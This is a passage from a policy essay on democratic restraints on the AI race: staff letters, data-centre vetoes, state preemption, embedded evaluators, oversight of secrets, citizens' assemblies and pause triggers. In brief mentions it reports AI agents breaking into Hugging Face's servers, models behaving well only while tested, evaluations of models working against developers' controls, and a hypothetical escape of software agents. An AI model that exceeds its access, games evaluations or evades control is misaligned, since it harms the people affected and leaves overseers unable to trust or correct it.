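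By July 2026 many employees were openly worried about the race. More than 1,300 of them eventually signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Stan (2026) explained in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that they wanted the option to slow down in case they needed it, but were not asking anyone to do so yet.

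The letter had management's support. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. Some signatories wanted more from their employers. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped that laboratories would start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. But the letter addressed its request to the US government and did not require companies to do anything.

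No company is known to have slowed down because of the letter. OpenAI paused its model training that summer, but Altman's reason was that its own agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The letter may have made it easier for executives to support Amodei's call in September, since they knew many of their best researchers would approve, but the White House Accord that followed included no promise to slow down.

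On 9 October OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reported both accounts of the dismissals. OpenAI described a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or to speaking out.

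The researchers accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said managers had objected to how he communicated with METR, the independent evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. The researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. All three feared that the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

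Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared. Companies have legitimate secrets, and a careless disclosure to an evaluator or competitor could speed up the race. But OpenAI wrote the policies, investigated the alleged violations and decided the penalty. The people it dismissed were among those who dealt with its outside monitors. Under this arrangement, employees take a considerable risk when they pass on uncomfortable facts, even if OpenAI behaved properly in this case.

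Employees have the most power when they are hard to replace and agree with one another. Google could meet its employees' demands over Project Maven by giving up only a small contract. Slowing the development of new models would cost an AI company far more, and its employees, who often own shares, would bear some of that cost.

### Communities that refuse data centres

Unlike panels and employees, local governments have the legal power to say no. AI companies need land, electricity and water for their data centres, and usually need a council, county board or regulator to approve the plans. Opponents have used this power on a large scale. The table gives the newest counts for the United States, which differ partly in whether they cover delays, cancellations or both.

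| Counted by | Period in 2026 | What it counted | Projects | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Data Center Watch** | January to March | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| **Data Center Watch** | April to June | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| **Relae** | July to September | Stopped by community opposition | 16 | $64 billion |
| **Heatmap** | July to September | Cancelled after sustained opposition | Not given | $130 billion |

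*Q1 2026*, by the research group Data Center Watch, called the first quarter's total the largest on record. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives the group's second-quarter figures and reports that its researchers had found 843 opposition groups in 49 states. Relae, a climate company, had counted only seven stopped projects in the third quarter of 2025 (Johnson, 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*). *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) gives the value of the investment halted in the third quarter of 2026.

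The highest estimate comes from the energy news site Heatmap, which reported in *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) that developers had cancelled at least $260 billion of projects in the first nine months of the year. About half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026 were cancelled. Heatmap thinks its total is too low because developers disclose the cost of only about 60 per cent of projects.

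Some governments now act before a developer arrives. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) cites a pause in Cleveland and a moratorium in New York on new hyperscale data centres, the largest kind. Earlier in the year, Maine's legislature came within one House vote of a statewide ban.

These decisions stopped individual projects, but it is harder to say how much they slowed the national build-up. Heatmap puts the largest technology companies' spending on data centres and AI at more than $800 billion in 2026. Suppose the developers of the cancelled projects would have spread their $260 billion over four years, or $65 billion a year. That is about 8 per cent of the 2026 figure. If computing capacity were doubling every year, having 8 per cent less of it would set the country back by about six weeks.

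The true delay may be shorter, because a developer can often try somewhere else. Microsoft withdrew its plan for a data centre in Caledonia, Wisconsin, in October 2025 after residents objected, and said it would look for another site nearby. The totals do not separate projects that moved from those that were abandoned. If half of the lost capacity reappeared elsewhere, the setback in this example would be three weeks. Developers also have many other projects planned. Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Face 'Arc of Outrage,' But Consultant Has a Plan* counts 3,146 American projects, worth about $3 trillion, with construction due to start between 2026 and 2030.

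But the delay could grow. A developer that loses in one county can easily move to another that will accept its project, but moving becomes much harder once whole states refuse such projects. Heatmap reports that about $1 trillion of planned investment now faces meaningful opposition. If half of that investment had the same outcome as this year's contested projects, the effect on the race would be hard to dismiss.

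Many opponents would also accept a data centre on better terms, so a local veto restrains the race only as long as companies cannot resolve the complaints behind it. In August 2025, Tucson's city council voted unanimously against annexing the site of Project Blue, a data centre complex that would then have received city water. The developer switched the design to air cooling and went ahead under county rules. This saved a good deal of water, but the complex could still train AI. People who object to higher electricity bills may be content if the company pays for its own power station.

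### Who may regulate

Companies that dislike state rules can ask the federal government to override, or preempt, them. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that would have done this. Its opponents included attorneys general from both parties, 17 Republican governors and child safety groups. Senators tried tying the ban to federal broadband money and then shortening it to five years, but a compromise between two Republicans collapsed. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from Trump's tax and spending bill.

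Supporters of the ban on state regulation warned about China, but only one senator voted for it in the end. This is evidence against the view that rivalry with China always wins the argument in Washington. However, the margin exaggerates the strength of the opposition. Several senators had supported some version of the ban until it was clear that it would fail, and voting to let states regulate does not imply support for slowing development.

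After supporters failed to attach a similar ban to the annual defence bill, Trump signed an order in December 2025 that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the order, he also threatened some states' broadband funding and told officials to draft a law that would override state rules. A president cannot repeal state laws by order, so these laws stayed in force unless a court or Congress intervened. By September 2026, some members of Congress wanted federal rules for a different reason. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026) quotes a letter in which House members called recent events "warning shots" and urged their leaders to respond.

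The Senate's vote protected states' power to regulate AI, and in September 2025 California used that power to pass the most important state law on advanced AI. The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it bars them from punishing employees who warn of catastrophic risks. These duties may make companies more careful and their staff more willing to speak up, but they don't limit how fast a company trains its models or how many chips it buys.

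People who sent comments on the AI Action Plan had much less influence than the senators, because the administration had left only the details open. Many of the comments came from individuals, including artists and writers who did not want companies to train models on their work without permission. The table compares some of the requests with the text the White House published in July 2025.

| Subject | Request | What the plan contained |
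|---|---|---|
| **State AI laws** | OpenAI wanted federal relief from them | A policy of steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome rules |
| **Data centres** | OpenAI and Anthropic wanted faster approval and more electricity | Faster permits and support for new power supplies |
| **Security risks** | Anthropic wanted the government to test powerful models | Evaluations by a centre in the Commerce Department |
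| **Copyright** | Artists wanted control over their work, and OpenAI wanted freedom to train on it | Nothing |

The companies got much of what they asked for, but that doesn't prove that their comments persuaded anyone. In January, before the consultation opened, Trump had ordered officials to remove barriers to AI development, so he and OpenAI may have already wanted the same things. The section on testing is more interesting because an administration hostile to burdensome rules still accepted that some models might be dangerous. But public comments don't appear to have made any part of the plan less focused on racing.

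### Whether limits favour the largest companies

A common objection to all such limits is that big companies can afford to comply with them and small ones cannot. A rule that costs every developer $10 million a year takes 0.1 per cent of the revenue of a company with sales of $10 billion, but 10 per cent for one with sales of $100 million. European resistance to genetically modified crops may have helped the largest seed companies in this way.

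Limits on construction have a similar effect because they protect companies that have already built. Suppose an established company has 10 gigawatts of data centres and plans 5 more, a newcomer has 1 and plans 4, and local opponents block 40 per cent of all new capacity.

| | Established company | Newcomer | Established company's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All plans go ahead** | 15 GW | 5 GW | 75% |
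| **Opponents block 40% of new capacity** | 13 GW | 3.4 GW | 79% |

The build-up is smaller, and the leader is further ahead. In practice the gap could be even wider, since a large company can afford better lawyers and has more sites to choose from.

Much of the industry makes the same complaint about limits on publishing models' weights. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes a July 2026 letter in which 235 companies, including Nvidia, Amazon and later OpenAI, argued that relying on a few closed models weakens competition and creates single points of failure. Many signatories sell chips or computing power to small developers or build products on free models, so they had commercial reasons to argue this, but that does not make the argument wrong.

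The objection that state rules favor the leading companies is weaker when a law spares small ones. California's strictest duties apply only to developers of very large models that have annual revenue above $500 million. OpenAI, Google and Meta also pressed for federal preemption of state rules, which they would probably have welcomed if the rules favored them. Anthropic opposed the ten-year ban and supported California's law, which fits the objection better but also fits the company's stated worries about safety.

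Concentration may not make a race worse. In the model by Armstrong and his colleagues, adding more teams usually makes a disaster more likely, since each has more rivals to outrun. A few large companies would also be easier to inspect than dozens of small ones, and could reach an agreement more easily. The main reason for doubt comes from Acemoglu and Johnson's work on countervailing power. Companies that emerge from a period of limits with fewer competitors and more money are better able to lobby against the next limit, and the public would still have only consultation and local vetoes to use against them.

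## The institutions that restraint would need

Although a county council can refuse a data centre, no member of the public can stop an AI company from training its next model. A right to stop it would achieve little by itself. People would also need reliable information about what companies and governments were building, someone to oversee the programmes that have to stay secret, and time to form a considered view. Rivals would need to see that a country had slowed down before they had reason to follow. Institutions that do these jobs already exist, mostly in other fields.

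### Evaluators inside the companies

AI companies used to let outsiders test a finished model shortly before its release. These tests have become less informative because models increasingly recognise them and may behave well only during the test. Evaluators working inside the companies could learn more, according to Sizov (2026) in *Anthropic та OpenAI хочуть впровадити оцінювачів безпеки*, a Ukrainian report on interviews by the news site TechCrunch. They could compare copies of a model saved at different points in its training, find out when a worrying habit first appeared, and read the logs to check the company's own account. Alexander Meinke of the evaluation group Apollo Research, for example, wanted to know whether an AI had ever tried to undermine its own safety training.

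Disclosure duties, such as California's requirement that the largest developers publish safety plans, let evaluators compare what a company promised with what it does. Voters, regulators and rivals then learn of a breach from someone outside the company, and a company that expects this has a reason to follow its plan.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators employee-like access, and each company chose its own evaluators. METR is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it uses a significant amount of their computing for free. In August, it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months. Anthropic also works with the consulting firm Accenture, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on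 independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it. METR meets that standard more easily than Accenture, which makes money by helping businesses adopt AI.

The companies still decide how much risk is too much. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wrote the principles it wanted assessors to follow, including time for the company to fix problems before the assessors published.

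By early December the two companies had arranged these assessments, among others:

| Company | Evaluator | Terms | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | METR | Six people with employee-like access | How much AI speeds up the company's research |
| **OpenAI** | Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models work against their developers' controls |
| **OpenAI** | Transluce | Staff on site for six weeks | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch faults such as deception |
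| **OpenAI** | METR | Access to records of one large training run | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests may have missed |
| **OpenAI** | Goodfire | Researchers working inside the company | What happens inside models during training |

METR's work at Anthropic produced the first published result. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version of the same report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative (Brinsa 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

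According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic could not veto METR's conclusions. It could, however, remove confidential evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, arguing that this evidence could help other developers speed up. That reason is respectable in a race, but it left readers to take METR's judgement on trust. The report still prompted calls for new regulation.

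OpenAI's terms were tighter. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with someone the company has not approved. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz quotes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and concludes that the programme is welcome but falls short of Altman's promise. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work existed yet and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Apollo did win the right to publicly disclose the limits on its work,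 including any refusal to confirm a statement.

Amodei compared METR's role to that of banking supervisors. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties back them up. An evaluator that finds a breach at an AI company can publish it, but cannot fine the company or stop its training.

Another weakness is that companies choose their own evaluators, and an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. Factories there picked and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The experiment, reported in 2013 by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and their colleagues, instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and spot-checked their work. The auditors became 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories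 polluted less. A regulator could likewise assign evaluators to AI companies, and a levy on those companies could pay for them.

### Overseeing what has to stay secret

A government may have good reasons to hide a weapon from its rivals, but doing so also hides it from voters. *Democracy Declassified* (2014), by the political scientist Michael Colaresi, argues that citizens cannot tell whether a leader is keeping a secret to protect them or to cover up waste, failure or a false alarm, so they may withhold support even from a programme they need. Colaresi's solution is retrospective oversight, which gives leaders less reason to abuse secrecy because they expect the truth to come out. Legislators with security clearance examine secret programmes, and laws require the records to be released once they are no longer much use to an enemy.

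The sooner governments open secret records, the less an official can expect to gain by exaggerating a rival's progress. Suppose exaggerating wins her 3 points of support but loses her 10 if the truth emerges while she is still in public life. If the records open after five years, when she has a 50 per cent chance of still being there, she expects to lose 5 points and does better to be honest. If they open after 25 years, when the chance is 5 per cent, she expects to lose only 0.5 and does better to exaggerate. Technical secrets about AI may go out of date within a year or two, so governments could publish many of them much sooner than the design of a warhead.

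The United States has the best-known version of this system. After a series of spying scandals, both houses of Congress set up permanent intelligence committees in the 1970s. Their members read classified files, question officials and approve secret budgets. Inspectors general, who work inside the agencies but also report to Congress, can investigate matters that an agency would not disclose on its own.

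Britain had no such committee when it developed Chevaline, an upgrade to help its submarine missiles get past the defences around Moscow. Governments of both parties spent about £1 billion on it before the defence secretary told Parliament what it was in January 1980. By then, a vote could not have saved much of the money.

Legislators who learn of a secret programme in time can stop it. In December 1975 the US Senate voted 54 to 22 to cut off money for the CIA's covert war in Angola, days after newspapers had revealed how large it was. The House agreed the next month. But Soviet arms and Cuban troops kept arriving, and the side they supported won.

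The main objection is that cleared legislators may know about an abuse and be unable to tell anyone. Senator Ron Wyden knew that the National Security Agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, but could only hint at it. In March 2013 he publicly asked the director of national intelligence whether the agency collected data on millions of Americans, and the director said no. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden leaked documents revealing it. Inspectors can also be dismissed. President Trump fired about 17 inspectors general within days of returning to office in January 2025.

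Oversight may not slow a race even when it works. Colaresi expected it to make democracies stronger competitors, because citizens who trust that abuses will be exposed are more willing to pay for defence. Oversight could prevent a build-up based on a false alarm and still help a country win a race that its citizens thought necessary.

### Judgement by lot

Evaluators and legislators can find out what a programme does, but somebody has to decide how much danger to accept for a lead over rivals. Advocates of citizens' assemblies would put that question to ordinary people after giving them time to learn about it. DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes assemblies, cites a count of almost 600 assemblies by November 2021, on subjects from drug policy to city planning.

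Organisers usually choose an assembly's members in two draws. They send invitations to a large random sample, then draw the assembly from those who accept, so that it matches the population in age, sex, region and education. The second draw matters because the people who accept differ from the wider population. Suppose half the country is worried about AI, and 8 per cent of worried people accept an invitation but only 4 per cent of the others do. Of 10,000 people invited, 400 worried people and 200 others accept, so two thirds of the volunteers are worried. Matching by age and sex alone would leave most of this imbalance. Organisers can remove it by also asking volunteers whether they are worried about AI and drawing equal numbers from each group.

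Members then meet over several weekends for discussions run by trained facilitators, and vote on recommendations at the end. An advisory group usually helps to choose the experts and campaigners they hear, but the sponsor writes the question, which gives it a good deal of control. For example, if a government asks an assembly how to win the AI race safely, the assembly can hardly recommend leaving the race.

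Ireland's parliament gave five subjects to an assembly of 99 citizens and a judge, which sat from 2016 to 2018. The members recommended replacing the constitution's near-total ban on abortion. A parliamentary committee studied their report, and in May 2018 66 per cent of voters approved the change. The assembly's work on climate helped shape a 2021 law, while its reports on ageing, referendums and parliamentary terms had much less effect.

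In France, 150 citizens spent nine months, starting in October 2019, developing proposals to cut greenhouse gas emissions fairly. President Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but he rejected three of the 149 almost immediately.

| Assembly | Who counted | What became of the recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| **Ireland, 2016–18** | By subject, as above | Major change on two of five subjects, or 40% |
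| **France, 2019–20** | The news site Reporterre, March 2021 | 10% taken up unchanged, 37% altered, 53% rejected |
| **France, 2019–20** | Advocates of assemblies, later | More than 60% implemented |

The last figure comes from *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, which argues for governing AI through people chosen by lot. The two French counts differ so much partly because the government acted on some proposals later, and partly because people disagree about whether a weakened proposal counts as implemented. The members gave the government 3.3 out of 10 for its response.

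Ireland's abortion recommendation had two advantages over most of the French ones. Politicians had avoided the subject for years and welcomed help with it, and a binding referendum followed. Many of the French proposals would have cost particular industries money, and only the government and parliament could put them into effect.

Advocates who have considered AI mostly want assemblies to decide questions of value. An assembly could decide what AI should never do, how much risk a country should accept for the benefits, and what officials may do in an emergency. After an emergency, another assembly could judge whether officials had stayed within those limits. Few advocates would ask an assembly to work out why a swarm of software agents had escaped, or how to respond within hours. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* goes further and proposes several standing juries, including one for safety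 review, but that jury would have to rely heavily on technical evidence that only specialists could check.

The model of Roussel and colleagues shows where expert authority might end. Experts could estimate the chance that racing would lead to a loss of control over superintelligence, but they have no special authority on how bad that would be compared with losing to China.

An assembly would still struggle to judge the claim that China is about to overtake America, since much of the evidence is secret. Legislators with security clearances could give it an agreed summary, but its members would then depend on people who might have their own reasons to raise alarm.

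### Power to stop

The oldest decision right over a technology is control of its funding. A government needs the legislature's approval for each year's spending, so a majority can end a programme by refusing to fund it, as Congress did with the supersonic airliner in 1971. A legislature could end a government AI project the same way, but it could not stop most of the present race, because private investors fund it. To control privately funded development, it would have to require a licence for the largest training runs.

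A vote also takes time, and members may lose their nerve when a rival is close. With a preset trigger, lawmakers agree on a measurable limit at which a developer has to pause, and on the conditions for resuming. Medical researchers already work this way. In 2002 an independent board monitoring a large American trial of hormone treatment found that breast cancers had passed a limit set in advance, and the researchers stopped the treatment about three years early.

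In November, Amodei proposed a similar idea, a speed limit on self-improving AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists it among the five principles for legislation in Amodei's essay, along with embedded evaluators.

Such a limit would be hard to apply to an estimate like METR's 1.97. Suppose a law required a company to pause once AI had doubled the speed of its research, and the estimate had a standard error of 0.3. The chance that the true figure was above 2 would then be about 46 per cent. If the regulator had to prove a breach, the company could carry on. If the company had to show with 90 per cent confidence that it was below the limit, it would have to pause at any estimate above about 1.6. Lawmakers would therefore need to decide who bears the burden of proof as well as what the limit is.

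Companies have set triggers for themselves, but competition can lead them to weaken these. In the April 2025 version of its safety framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A legal trigger would at least bind every company in the country, but it would not bind China, and a government that feared China would want to suspend the trigger just as it took effect.

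### A witness for Washington and Beijing

Landemore and Tang propose a global citizens' assembly to solve this problem. Inspectors would establish whether each country was holding back, and both governments could accept the assembly's account because neither controlled it.

The two governments might see its independence differently. If 1,000 members were chosen in proportion to each country's population, about 170 would come from China and 42 from the United States. Nearly four fifths would come from elsewhere, which should prevent either country from dominating. But an American president could object that Chinese members outnumbered Americans by four to one and might not be free to speak. China could object to any member who criticised its government.

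Speed is a more immediate difficulty. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, made an early case for choosing AI's governors by lot. By August 2026 Landemore thought there might not be enough time for a full process held in person, and proposed three stages:

1. Chatbots that already reach hundreds of millions of people would ask what they want from AI, and produce a draft set of principles within months.
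2. People would discuss the draft with one another online, with AI systems helping to run the meetings.
3. National and local assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly that could approve, change or replace the draft.

The first stage is feasible. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 of its users in 159 countries in a week. But the companies would be running a consultation about their own conduct. They would also be using models whose values, Landemore admits, are often more extreme than those of the average person in any of the countries surveyed. She suggests using several companies' models to check one another, and wants the United Nations to convene the last stage so that the companies do not own the result. Until then, the consultation would depend on some of the parties it was meant to monitor.

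A global assembly of 100 people chosen by lottery presented a declaration to the UN climate conference in 2021, but no government had to act on it. Patel and Wilson described work on a permanent successor, whose backers include Brazil, Ireland and Vanuatu. In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies proposes "docking points" in international talks, where officials would have to consider, but not follow, what public deliberations had concluded.

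Governments could also negotiate directly. In September 2026 the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* urged the two countries to discuss a slower pace at their AI talks that month. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* describes them as beginning to agree about the most catastrophic dangers. An agreement between governments could include inspections and penalties, which an assembly cannot impose. The assembly's best chance of influence would be to make it embarrassing for either government to refuse such talks or abandon a deal.

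### Publics that last

When a panel has reported, its members go home, and a government that dislikes the report can wait for people to forget it. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han think this weakness comes from more than a lack of formal powers. They see democracy as mostly a continuing contest between organised groups, whereas they think advocates of assemblies picture it as reasonable individuals discussing the common good. People learn to compromise by working with the same allies and opponents for years, and groups accept a defeat because they expect another chance to win. A temporary panel can supplement these long-term relationships between groups but can't replace them.

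Farrell and Han give the example of the formula that decides which American patients receive donated kidneys. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, but patients and donors' families forced their way into it. The groups took a decade to agree on a formula that most of them could accept, and by then there was a community that cared about how it worked. Their other example is ISAIAH, a Minnesota coalition whose members include churches, Islamic centres and childcare workers. It helped win a large package of social legislation in 2023, although its allies had only a one-seat majority in the state senate.

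The earlier evidence mostly supports them. Participation in civil society was more closely linked with peace than elections were, and lasting campaigns helped to stop the supersonic airliner. A decade is far too long for a decision about next year's models. But existing organisations, such as unions, churches and the hundreds of groups opposing data centres, could press for action on an assembly's findings long after it closes.

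However, lasting organisations can encourage races as well as restrain them. Britain's Navy League, an organised public of the kind Farrell and Han describe, campaigned for more battleships when no independent panel had examined the claims about Germany.
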